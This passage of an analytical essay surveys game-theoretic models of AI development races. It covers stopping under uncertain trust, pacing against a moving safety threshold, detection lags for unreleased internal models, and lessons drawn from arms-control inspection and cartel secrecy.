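Fast detection shortens this contest by shrinking the reward for winning it. At a detection rate of 10, going second is worth only 0.63 more than going first, while each time unit of joint delay lowers a firm's payoff by about 6.6. Holding out makes sense only if the rival will probably give in within about a tenth of a time unit. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that with fast enough detection, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most of the same order as the average detection lag. In this example, their proof covers only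 detection rates above about 18, or average lags shorter than about a twentieth of a time unit. At rates between 1/15 and 18, the firms are sure to stop, but the proof doesn't limit how long they take.

### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has known that if it stopped, its rival would stop too. Fudenberg and Koh now add the possibility that the rival is what economists call a crazy type, which never stops, whatever it sees. Such a rival need not be mad, since a developer that thought the technology harmless would behave the same way.

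Trust is the belief that the rival is not of this kind. Fudenberg and Koh measure it in odds, the chance that the rival is rational divided by the chance that it never stops. Odds of 0.1 mean a chance of about 9 percent. A firm that stops beside a rival that never will gets

N = 1/(r + λ + β),

or 0.74 in the example. It would have got R = 1.18 by racing on, so misplaced trust costs it 0.44.

There are two ways to stop. In simultaneous stopping, both firms stop at an agreed date without waiting for proof. Each is then tempted to run on past the date until it has confirmation. Against a rational rival, which has stopped as agreed, this temptation costs a firm the difference between 10 and V. Against a rival that never stops, it saves the firm 0.44. Simultaneous stopping therefore holds only if

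odds ≥ (R − N)/(1/r − V).

In sequential stopping, one firm stops first and relies on the other to follow. If the other is rational, the first firm gets F instead of R, and otherwise it loses 0.44. Going first is therefore worthwhile only if

odds ≥ (R − N)/(F − R).

These two conditions divide the range of trust levels into three zones. At a detection rate of 0.5, V is 5.45 and F is 3.24, so the thresholds are 0.44/4.55 = 0.096 and 0.44/2.07 = 0.211.

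| Detection rate | Low trust | Medium trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | odds below 0.096 | 0.096 to 0.211 | above 0.211 |
| 0.8 | odds below 0.122 | 0.122 to 0.145 | above 0.145 |

With low trust, both firms race forever in every equilibrium and disaster is certain, even if both are rational and would each get a payoff of 10 by stopping together. Neither firm will risk stopping because each thinks the other is unlikely to cooperate.

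With medium trust, stopping simultaneously and racing endlessly are both equilibria. Two rational firms can agree on a date to stop and keep to it, because each would be worse off if it kept racing until it had proof that the other had stopped. If they haven't set a date and each expects the other to race, neither will stop first.

When trust is high, stopping first is worthwhile, so it can't be an equilibrium for both firms to always race forever, though there may still be some chance that they do. If each firm expects a rational rival to stop at some point, then the longer it goes without any sign that the rival has stopped, the more it suspects that the rival never will, and the less willing it becomes to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most the square of the high-trust threshold divided by the actual odds that the rival is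 rational. At a detection rate of 0.8 and even odds, this bound is 0.145 squared, or about 2 percent. It rises to about 8 percent if there is only a one-third chance that the rival is rational.

### Why faster detection works both ways

Raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.8 narrows the medium zone from both sides. Sequential stopping becomes easier because the firm that stops first is exposed for less time, but simultaneous stopping becomes harder because a firm that continues until it has proof gets that proof sooner and loses less by waiting. The medium zone disappears at a detection rate of about 0.91, where the two thresholds meet at odds of 0.13.

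The following table shows what a firm can expect from each option when the odds that its rival is rational are 0.09, or a chance of about 8 percent. The columns for stopping on the agreed date and for waiting for proof assume that a rational rival stops on that date. The column for stopping first assumes that a rational rival races until it learns that the firm has stopped.

| Detection rate | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Both race forever |
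|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

At a rate of 0.4, a firm does slightly better by stopping on the date than by waiting, so a joint stop can hold. At a rate of 1, both firms would rather wait, so neither stops. Stopping first is still worse for a firm than racing at that rate, and becomes worthwhile only at a rate of 2.

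The exact turning points are detection rates of about 0.43 and 1.79. Rivals with this much trust could stop together if news of a stop took 2.3 time units or more to arrive on average. If better monitoring cut that lag to one unit, they would race to ruin in every equilibrium. Neither would stop first unless the lag fell below 0.56 units. Even then the guarantee is weak, because at a detection rate of 2 the bound allows a 90 percent chance that two rational firms race forever, and with instant detection it still allows a 30 percent chance.

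Below a certain level of trust, no detection speed helps. In this example, no firm stops first if the odds are below 0.049, and no joint stop holds if they are below 0.074. Slower news doesn't lower the second threshold, because a firm that expects slow news is tempted instead to stop slightly after the agreed date, without waiting for any proof.

These thresholds are low because the example assumes such a high hazard. With the hazard at 1, the medium zone runs from a 9 to a 17 percent chance that the rival is rational. If the hazard were 0.6, a firm would need to put that chance at 38 percent or more before any kind of stop was possible at a detection rate of 0.5, and there would be no medium zone. The directions in which the thresholds move are a safer guide than their size.

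The model also uses one detection rate for both firms, which leaves out cases where one is easier to observe than the other. A firm that stops first benefits if its rival can see this quickly, but a firm that can see its rival quickly is tempted to wait for proof that the rival has stopped. If only A became easier to observe, A would have more reason to stop first and B would have more reason to let it. That helps if the firms stop one after the other, with A first, but it makes B less reliable if both have agreed to stop on a set date.

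### Permanent stops, two equal firms and risk that ends

Fudenberg and Koh treat stops as permanent because teams, infrastructure and organization are costly to rebuild. This assumption fits closing a research programme better than it fits a delay such as Anthropic's, which had a restart date from the beginning. Because stops are permanent, a rival that learns of one knows the firm has left the race for good. Permanence also makes stopping first risky, because a firm can't resume if no rival follows.

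If firms could restart, the first to stop would risk less, but rivals could also infer less from its stop. A rival could stop in reply, wait for the first firm to dismantle its programme, and start again. The combined effect on restraint is not obvious, and *Racing to Ruin* leaves it open. Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to slow down and speed up again in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

The restriction to two firms matters more for the results on trust than for the ceiling. The ceiling argument works for any number of firms, given instant observation and common knowledge of rationality, but the zones are worked out only for two. More rivals would presumably make stopping first riskier, since the hazard continues if even one of them never stops. A firm that gave each of five independent rivals a 50 percent chance of being rational would put the chance that all five are rational at about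 3 percent.

Fudenberg and Koh extend the model so that the hazard rises with the number of firms still running. They find that the ceiling depends only on the hazard that a single firm creates, so adding developers does not lower it. The argument again works backward from the last firm, which by then faces only the hazard it creates itself.

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are also equally capable, so the question of which should stop first doesn't arise. *Pause from Behind* argues that under certain conditions the laggard should stop first. If the laggard can't win, it may do best to stop and credibly show the leader that it has. The leader may then find it best to pause too, until the laggard resumes or the risk has fallen as far as it seems likely to. This argument requires that the leader can restart, which Fudenberg and Koh rule out.

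The results depend most on the assumption that risk ends with development, which makes a joint stop worth 10 in the example, compared with 1.18 for a race. In Gan's model, stopping development removes only part of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh consider the opposite extreme in another extension, where the hazard stays forever at the level it had reached when the last firm stopped.

If the hazard outlasts development, a firm at the frontier can't escape the existing hazard by stopping and can only avoid adding to it. The ceiling is then the point where the proportional gain in profit falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which further development raises the hazard. In the market-share example, this expression never exceeds 0.4, while the gain for two level firms is always 0.8. The ceiling at 3.5 therefore disappears, and Fudenberg and Koh's theorem no longer limits how far the firms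 go. In the example used for the trust zones, the hazard is constant, so λ′ is zero. If that hazard outlasted development, a firm would have no reason to stop, even if it saw its rival stop at once and trusted it completely.

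## Models in which firms can slow down, resume and hide internal progress

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, followed *Racing to Ruin* in September 2026. In its model, firms can change speed at any time, and the danger fades as safety research catches up.

### A moving safety threshold

At every moment, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

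The hazard is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that may grow with the frontier's distance from the threshold. A pause above the threshold doesn't end the danger at once, because the firms have to wait for safety to catch up. Pacing here means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed g and run no risk.

As in *Racing to Ruin*, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and r the discount rate. Here α is always larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. For two firms level with each other and with the threshold, pacing forever is worth

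P = 1/[r − g(α − β)]

for each unit of current profit. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, racing forever is worth

R = 1/[r − (α − β) + λ].

When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the growing hazard.

### Where pacing can last

Profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both firms race than when both pace, but racing carries the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than this difference in growth, racing is worth more to both firms, and joint pacing cannot last because either firm could secure at least R by racing, whatever the other did.

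A leader that paces while its rival races gives up more. The rival's progress hurts the leader whether or not it paces, so by pacing it loses all the growth from its own extra progress, (1 − g)α. It will pace against a rival that always races only if the hazard exceeds this higher figure.

The two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions. The middle column uses r = 3, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

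| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

These results apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions and the threshold. Letting strategies also depend on past actions changes little in the middle region. The threat to race forever after any breach sustains pacing there when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, which is the same condition as before.

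In the middle region, a firm would gain by racing if its rival kept pacing regardless, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Pacing lasts there only because the rival can see the breach and respond. Above the upper cutoff, a firm wouldn't gain by racing even if its rival never responded.

Faster safety research favours pacing. If the hazard is constant, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, which moves a hazard of 0.45 from the racing-only region to the pacing-only region. Faster safety research helps less when the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance from the threshold. The racing equilibrium can then survive even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm, because racing firms move away from the threshold slowly and racing stays fairly safe for a long time.

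The firms in this model know where the threshold is, how fast it moves and how large the hazard is. Real developers disagree about all of these. If one firm thought the hazard was 0.4 and the other thought it was 0.9, the first would race from a position where the second was willing to pace. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about the profits they would lose in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about the harm to society.

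### One slowdown, two outcomes

In one of the paper's examples, the leader has a capability of 0.20, which is at the safety threshold, and the follower has 0.10. The hazard grows with distance, and its effective value is 0.9, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. If the leader slows to the pace of safety research while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 time units.

If the follower is the type that always races, the leader has to start racing again, having used its lead for a short period of safety. Slowing down then earns the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout, so it prefers not to slow down.

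In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down and the follower catches up in the same way, but both then pace permanently. The slowdown is now worth about 0.370 to the leader under the paper's payoff formulas.

Whether the follower plans to reciprocate the leader's restraint or exploit it, it races until the firms are level. A follower that plans to reciprocate races because the longer it takes to catch up, the less attractive waiting is to the leader. The leader therefore can't tell from the follower's speed which one it plans to do until the lead is gone.

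In this example, a failed slowdown reduces the leader's payoff by about 1.5 percent, and a successful one raises it by about 7 percent. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader sees at least a 17 percent chance that the follower will pace once it has caught up. The loss from a failed slowdown is small because the leader can resume.

A larger lead makes the leader less willing to slow down. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, a leader at the threshold that is more than about 0.29 ahead does better to race, even if it is sure the follower would pace after catching up. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.04. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that a wide gap makes the leader careful. Their leader needs only to finish first, so it can use a surplus lead for safety and still win. In the model described here, a lead earns money at every moment,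 and the leader has to give it up before joint pacing can begin.

At a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms pause together only if they are no more than about 0.06 above the threshold. If they are further above it, waiting for safety research to catch up would expose them to the hazard for too long without any growth in profits, so they race even under the strategies that support pacing elsewhere. A joint pause is therefore easier to start while safety research is only slightly behind.

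A leader that speeds up may still slow down later. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a growing hazard in which the leader, already above the threshold, races a little further before it pauses and lets its rival catch up. Even a rival that could observe speeds perfectly would have to understand the leader's plan to interpret them.

### Progress that rivals can't see

The models so far assume that each firm immediately sees the other's capability. A developer's internal capability is the capability of the best AI models its own staff can use, and its deployed capability is that of the AI models available to outsiders. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a release produces evidence through user reports, outside research and press coverage, whereas internal use produces none unless the company chooses to disclose it.

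Based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The delay between internal access and public disclosure is sometimes known exactly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff first got access to an early version on 24 February. The company published the card 42 days later, on 7 April. Rivals were unaware of the model's development for longer than that, since the work began before anyone could use the model.

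Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay by a fixed lag, L. A model becomes visible, earns profits and creates danger only L time units after a firm develops it. Both firms have been pacing and know it. If one begins to race, the other keeps pacing for L time units, until it sees the evidence and starts racing too. By then the cheater has a lead of (1 − g)L, which is permanent because both firms now advance at full speed.

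With a constant hazard, the paper's formula for the value of cheating reduces to

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)R, where a = r − α + βg + λ.

The first term is the cheater's profit from models it builds while its rival is still pacing, and the second is its profit from models it builds afterwards. Without a lag, cheating is worth only R, the value of an open race. B(L) rises with the lag, and pacing can survive up to the longest tolerable lag, at which B(L) equals P.

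The paper gives no numerical example of this limit, so the table below applies its formula, again with r = 3, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The value of pacing is 0.400 in every row.

| Hazard | Open race (R) | Cheating that rivals never detect (1/a) | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
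| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

At a hazard of 0.4, pacing fails at any detection lag because firms already do better in an open race. At 1.0 or above, pacing can survive at every lag because a firm gains nothing by cheating, even if its rival never finds out. Between the cutoffs, pacing is possible only if cheating is detected quickly enough. When the hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the longest tolerable lag shrinks from about 0.61 time units to about 0.09.

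These figures don't translate directly into months. In the example, firms are so impatient that discounting alone removes 95 percent of a payoff's value in one time unit. A payoff loses 84 percent of its value over a lag of 0.61 and 23 percent over a lag of 0.09.

Faster safety research can make up for slow detection. At a hazard of 0.6, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the tolerable lag from 0.09 to 0.28, because a cheater then gains less ground on a pacing rival. Stronger rivalry also helps. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 at the same hazard lengthens the tolerable lag from 0.09 to 0.22, because a firm that suffers more from its rival's progress has more to fear from setting off a race.

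In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a shorter lag before firms learn of each other's internal progress never makes pacing harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news could undermine a joint stop because it gave each firm a reason to wait for proof that a possibly reckless rival had stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms are already pacing and neither doubts that the other is rational, so faster news only shortens the time a firm can cheat before its rival finds out. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through an outside evaluator embedded in the company. Such a commitment makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag they consider.

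### When hidden models are already at work

The weakest part of this account is its assumption that a model earns nothing and endangers nobody before release. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The same report attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents to unreleased models. Kwon and Casper add that companies often remove safeguards from internal versions and give them access to code and training systems that customers' models would not have.

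The effect on the longest tolerable lag depends on when a secret model's profits and danger begin. If both began with internal use, the limits in the table would stay the same, because the formula counts profit and hazard from the same moment. If danger began with internal use but profits came only with release, a firm that secretly raced would run the risk for the whole lag before earning anything extra. With the numbers above, secret racing would then no longer be worthwhile at any lag if the hazard were 0.6 or 0.9. This assumes that pacing firms keep their internal models, as well as their released ones, at the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh instead have the internal models of two pacing firms always gL ahead of the threshold, and assume that this is harmless.

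Early benefits, by contrast, shorten the tolerable lag, because an internal model that speeds up research lets a cheater build a lead larger than (1 − g)L before anyone notices. This effect is probably substantial, since METR attributed much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI.

The detection lag may also have no fixed end. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff heavily used a model the company didn't intend to release. Rivals learned of it from a risk report. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20 percent expected public release. A firm that can profit from a model without selling it can choose how long the lag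 lasts, unless it has to disclose the model some other way.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that if a developer publicly reveals a large shift of computing power to internal use, competitors may feel compelled to accelerate their own internal research. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's model, where openness supports pacing because each firm sees its rival pacing, but a firm that sees its rival racing also races.

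### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, mainly because its players can't respond to restraint. Two states race to deploy advanced AI, and the game ends when one of them does. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system works safely and is worth V, and otherwise both states suffer a harm H. If the first state to deploy gets all the value, it expects πV − (1 − π)H − I, and the other expects −(1 − π)H.

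Because the expected harm is the same for both, a state prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)H]/π. When V is between these two thresholds, in the "suicide region", states deploy even though they expect a net loss.

Suppose the cost is 1, the chance of safety is 80 percent and the harm is 20. States then deploy once the system is worth 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 6.25. Doubling the harm to 40 raises this break-even value to 11.25 but does not change the value at which states deploy.

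The harm cancels out because the calculation assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, a state would count the whole expected harm and hold back until V reached 6.25. The paper defends its assumption by describing a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. Fudenberg and Koh's racing equilibrium follows the same logic. When two firms are level and one is certain to race, the other can't reduce the hazard by slowing down, because its rival sets the frontier. Unlike the paper's model, theirs also lets the rival answer restraint with restraint. It also lets the rival punish a breach later, which can't happen in a game that ends with the first deployment.

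The follower's share of the system's value also affects when states rush to be first. With the same numbers, if the follower kept 40 percent, states would wait until V reached 6.25 before rushing, and with an equal split they would never rush. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning as long as there is no disaster, so it is closer to a model of a market than of a contest for permanent dominance.

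Distrust of a rival's safety work makes the preemption race worse. If a state believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 percent chance, following looks more dangerous than leading. At a harm of 10, the value at which it deploys falls from 1.25 to about 0.63, and at a harm of 20 it falls to zero. Greater harm does change behaviour in this case, because it makes the state that considers itself more careful hurry. Reliable evidence that the rival is just as careful would remove this extra pressure.

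The paper predicts that evidence about a rival's capability will have opposite effects early and late in the race. A leader that can verify that its rival is years from deployment can ignore the threat and wait until deployment is worth the risk. But a follower that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. The paper makes this part of its argument only in words, since none of its equations includes what a state knows about its rival's progress. The argument also depends on the race having a finish line. Fudenberg and Koh's race has none, so no firm ever sees that its rival is about to win and that this is its last chance to act.

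## Models of trust, inspection and too much information

Most of the race models above assume that a firm knows what its rival wants. They also assume that a firm that lets its rival watch it reveals only whether it is still developing, how fast, or how far it has got, and that this information is always true. Older work on arms and cartels drops these assumptions one at a time.

### Telling defence from offence

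*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) asks why states that all want peace still arm against each other. It attributes this to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also threaten Germany's colonies and trade, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

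Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether rivals can tell preparations to attack from preparations to defend.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can't tell them apart** | Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | States alarm each other, but each can be fairly safe |
| **Rivals can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show what they are, but aggression can still succeed | Peaceful states are safe and aggressors give themselves away |

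Jervis placed most of history in the top right cell and Europe before 1914 close to the top left. He added that Europe's leaders had misread their own technology. Trenches and machine guns strongly favoured the defender, and if the leaders had known this, they would have been in the bottom right cell. Which cell rivals are in therefore depends on what they believe about the technology, at least until they test it.

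In the top right cell, a state that keeps fewer arms than its likely opponent still shows that it is unable or unwilling to attack, at least for now. But the kinds of weapons it builds reveal its motives only in the bottom row. Jervis's example was the submarine-launched nuclear missile, which in the 1970s was probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and was a poor weapon against other submarines, so a state could build as many as it liked without threatening its rival's ability to retaliate. It could also show that it had no plans to attack by giving up research on anti-submarine weapons.

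AI development offers few such distinctions. A developer needs the same chips and engineers to keep up with a rival as to overtake it, so rivals can infer little about its motives from a large new data centre. Safety research looks more like a purely defensive investment, but in Stafford and colleagues' model it can make rivals more willing to deploy.

Jervis also considered how much a state loses if its rival cheats. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of acting on its fears. Conditions are best for cooperation when a state would lose little from being cheated but a lot from a complete breakdown. A developer with a wide lead meets the first condition. But if it is so far ahead that it would also lose little from a breakdown, its rivals cannot pressure it and have good reason to distrust it.

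A different problem arises when a breakdown would be very harmful. Suppose mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides. Each side gets 1 if both race, 2 if it alone shows restraint, 3 if both show restraint and 4 if it alone races. This game is called Chicken. If A visibly restrains itself, B will race, because racing gives it 4 and restraint only 3. If B has visibly committed itself to racing, A does best to restrain itself. A developer that publicly warns how disastrous a race would be may therefore invite its rivals to exploit it. This holds only if a sole racer expects to escape the disaster, since otherwise racing alone would not be worth 4.

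### A concession that only one kind of rival would make

Even where weapons or chips reveal nothing about motives, a costly concession might. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a two-round version of his model. Its payoffs are those of the two basic games introduced at the start, less 2:

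| | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety-seeker** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Exploiter** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Each developer knows its own type but not its rival's. Suppose each thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is a safety-seeker. In a single round, a safety-seeker would restrain itself only if it thought that chance was at least 50 percent. Two safety-seekers would therefore race, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

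Now suppose they first play a trial round, in which every payoff is multiplied by a stake α. Suppose also that a safety-seeker takes restraint in the trial round as proof that its rival is a safety-seeker too, and shows restraint in the main round only if it has that proof. The table gives each type's expected total payoff over both rounds.

| Stake α | Safety-seeker restrains | Safety-seeker races | Exploiter restrains | Exploiter races |
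|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.36 |

At a stake of 0.5, the safety-seeker does better by restraining itself in the trial round and the exploiter does better by racing. Restraint is then proof that a player is a safety-seeker, and two safety-seekers who have seen each other's restraint go on to cooperate at full stakes. At 0.9, restraint is too risky even for a safety-seeker. At 0.1, restraint isn't proof, because an exploiter would also restrain itself in order to cheat in the main round.

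With these payoffs, the trial round separates the two types when the stakes are between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t), where t is the initial chance that the rival is a safety-seeker. This range is never empty, which is why Kydd concluded that safety-seekers can always find a way to reassure each other. But it narrows quickly as trust falls, from 0.40–0.67 when t is 20 percent to 0.20–0.25 when t is 10 percent and 0.10–0.11 when t is 5 percent. A laboratory probably could not estimate its losses from a pause with that much precision.

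Jervis recommended breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. In Kydd's model, however, steps that are too small don't build trust. In the extreme case, the side making the concession gives up nothing, as when a developer that has run out of chips announces a pause. An exploiter would gain 0.4 by making the same announcement if anyone believed it. Nobody should believe it, so trust stays at 20 percent and both sides race in the main round.

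The signal also fails if a developer can secretly undo its concession. Suppose an exploiter announces a pause at a stake of 0.5 but carries on training. If nobody finds out, it gets 0.2 from the trial round and another 0.4 from the main round, compared with 0.2 in all from racing openly. Raising the stake doesn't deter it, because it never pays the cost. Everything now depends on the chance d that its rival detects the fraud. A rival that appears to have paused is a safety-seeker with probability

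t/[t + (1 − t)(1 − d)],

and this must reach one half before a safety-seeker will restrain itself at full stakes. Detection must therefore catch at least 75 percent of frauds if initial trust is 20 percent, and 89 percent if it is 10 percent. Rivals who trust each other least need the best inspection.

Some political scientists doubt that states are often in the useful range. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) argues that an advantage for defence, which Jervis welcomed, makes motives harder to read because every state adopts defensive forces, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to stand out. In Montgomery's view, states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

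Yoder and Haynes also note that racing in both rounds is an equilibrium at every stake. If nobody reads a pause as a sign of good faith, even a safety-seeker gains nothing by pausing. Kydd sets this equilibrium aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other enough, but it is harder to dismiss between developers who have never cooperated.

The model also assumes that restraint alone costs both types the same.

 

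That may not hold between developers. A rich exploiter with a wide lead may survive a pause that would ruin a safety-minded follower, and anyone who took the pause as a sign of trustworthiness would then trust the wrong developer.

### When proof of compliance exposes too much

Inspection can expose secret cheating, but it may reveal more than whether a state is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why arms agreements are rare even though arming is expensive and a state could prove that it is not arming by letting its rival look.

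In their model, B could arm, and A could respond with war or by building up its own forces. B can agree not to arm and can open itself to monitoring. An agreement must meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B would rather comply.
- **Security.** The monitoring must not teach A so much about B's weaknesses that A would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement.

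A simple example shows how the two sides' conditions for keeping an agreement can conflict. Suppose B gains 6 from cheating if A misses it and loses 4 if A catches it. B complies if the detection probability p is at least 0.6, because the expected loss, 4p, is then at least as large as the expected gain, 6(1 − p). Suppose also that the agreement is worth 5 to A, while breaking it is worth 2 + sp, where s measures how much militarily useful information comes with each increase in detection. A keeps the agreement only if p is at most 3/s. If s is greater than 5, no value of p satisfies both conditions.

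If s is 4, this upper limit is 0.75, and any level of inspection between 0.6 and 0.75 satisfies both sides. If s is 6, the limit falls to 0.5, so any inspection good enough to reassure A reveals too much for B to accept. In this example, no agreement is possible once s exceeds 5, even though both sides would gain from one.

The full model adds bargaining over the terms and lets B shut out the inspectors before it cheats, but agreement still fails when the least monitoring A needs exceeds the most B can safely allow. If A's own spies and satellites detect enough, B doesn't have to open up and this conflict doesn't arise. If monitoring reveals only whether B is complying (s = 0), an agreement is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring need not be perfect. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

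Their most detailed case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It had hidden such programmes before, so the United States could not rely on its own intelligence and needed intrusive inspections. But the United States was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Saddam lived in the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. The security office in charge of concealing the weapons programmes also handled his personal safety.

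Iraqi obstruction fits this account. Almost all the blocked inspections involved the palaces, the security office or similar sites, and in captured recordings Iraqi officials discuss the risk that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the two sides would have avoided the war without the conflict between transparency and security. That is a strong claim about a war with several possible causes, but the obstruction is harder to explain as an effort to hide weapons, since Iraq had none.

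Other cases fit the same pattern. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspectors. Britain resisted such inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. During the Cold War, the superpowers could verify limits on missiles in fixed silos by satellite, without inspectors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did need inspectors, and the superpowers agreed to it after designing inspections that revealed less about other weapons.

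Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. This figure shows how important the cases are, but not how much of that arming the conflict between transparency and security caused. They also judge how severe that conflict was largely from records of the same negotiations that its severity is meant to explain.

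Their theory gives reasons to expect that limits on AI will be hard to verify safely. They argue that verification is harder when the restricted technology is small, spread over many sites or similar to civilian technology, and they expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons. Inspection is also more dangerous when other secrets are close to what is being inspected. An inspector who reads a laboratory's training code to confirm that the laboratory has slowed down may learn how to build its model.

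Inspection in such a race is more dangerous for the leader, because a follower that inspects it may learn how to catch up, while the leader learns less that it can use. The leader is therefore likely to set the tighter limit on inspection. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect both sides and report only whether each complies, provided that both trust it to report honestly and to keep the other side's spies out.

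### Information that helps a cheater

In Coe and Vaynman's model, too much information ruins an agreement because the monitoring side exploits what it learns. Information can also harm cartels. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) shows that cartels can sometimes sustain higher profits if their members can't see one another's actions and results, because better information helps a firm find a more profitable way to cheat. An earlier version (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2017) ties the result to cartels in which each firm keeps to its home market. A firm that sees exactly how a rival's market is doing can choose the best moment to invade it.

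In *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2026) studied a real cartel that worked on this principle. Its firms agreed in advance who would win each auction. When the cartel feared defection, it kept the planned winning bid secret from the designated losers.

Suppose that the lowest bid wins a contract, doing the work costs 80, and the cartel's designated winner bids a random amount between 90 and 100. A loser that knows the bid can undercut it slightly and earn between 10 and 20, or 15 on average. If it doesn't know the bid, its best choice is to bid 90, which wins for certain but earns only 10. If staying in the cartel is worth 12 to the loser, it never cheats when the bid is secret. When it knows the bid, it cheats whenever that bid is above 92, which happens 80 percent of the time.

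The same mechanism could operate between two developers, A and B, that have agreed to go slowly. If B learned that A's next model was four months away and only slightly better than its own, B would know that a short sprint was enough to win. Without that information, B would have to sprint for longer and might still lose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower similarly uses knowledge of the gap to work out how much safety to give up.

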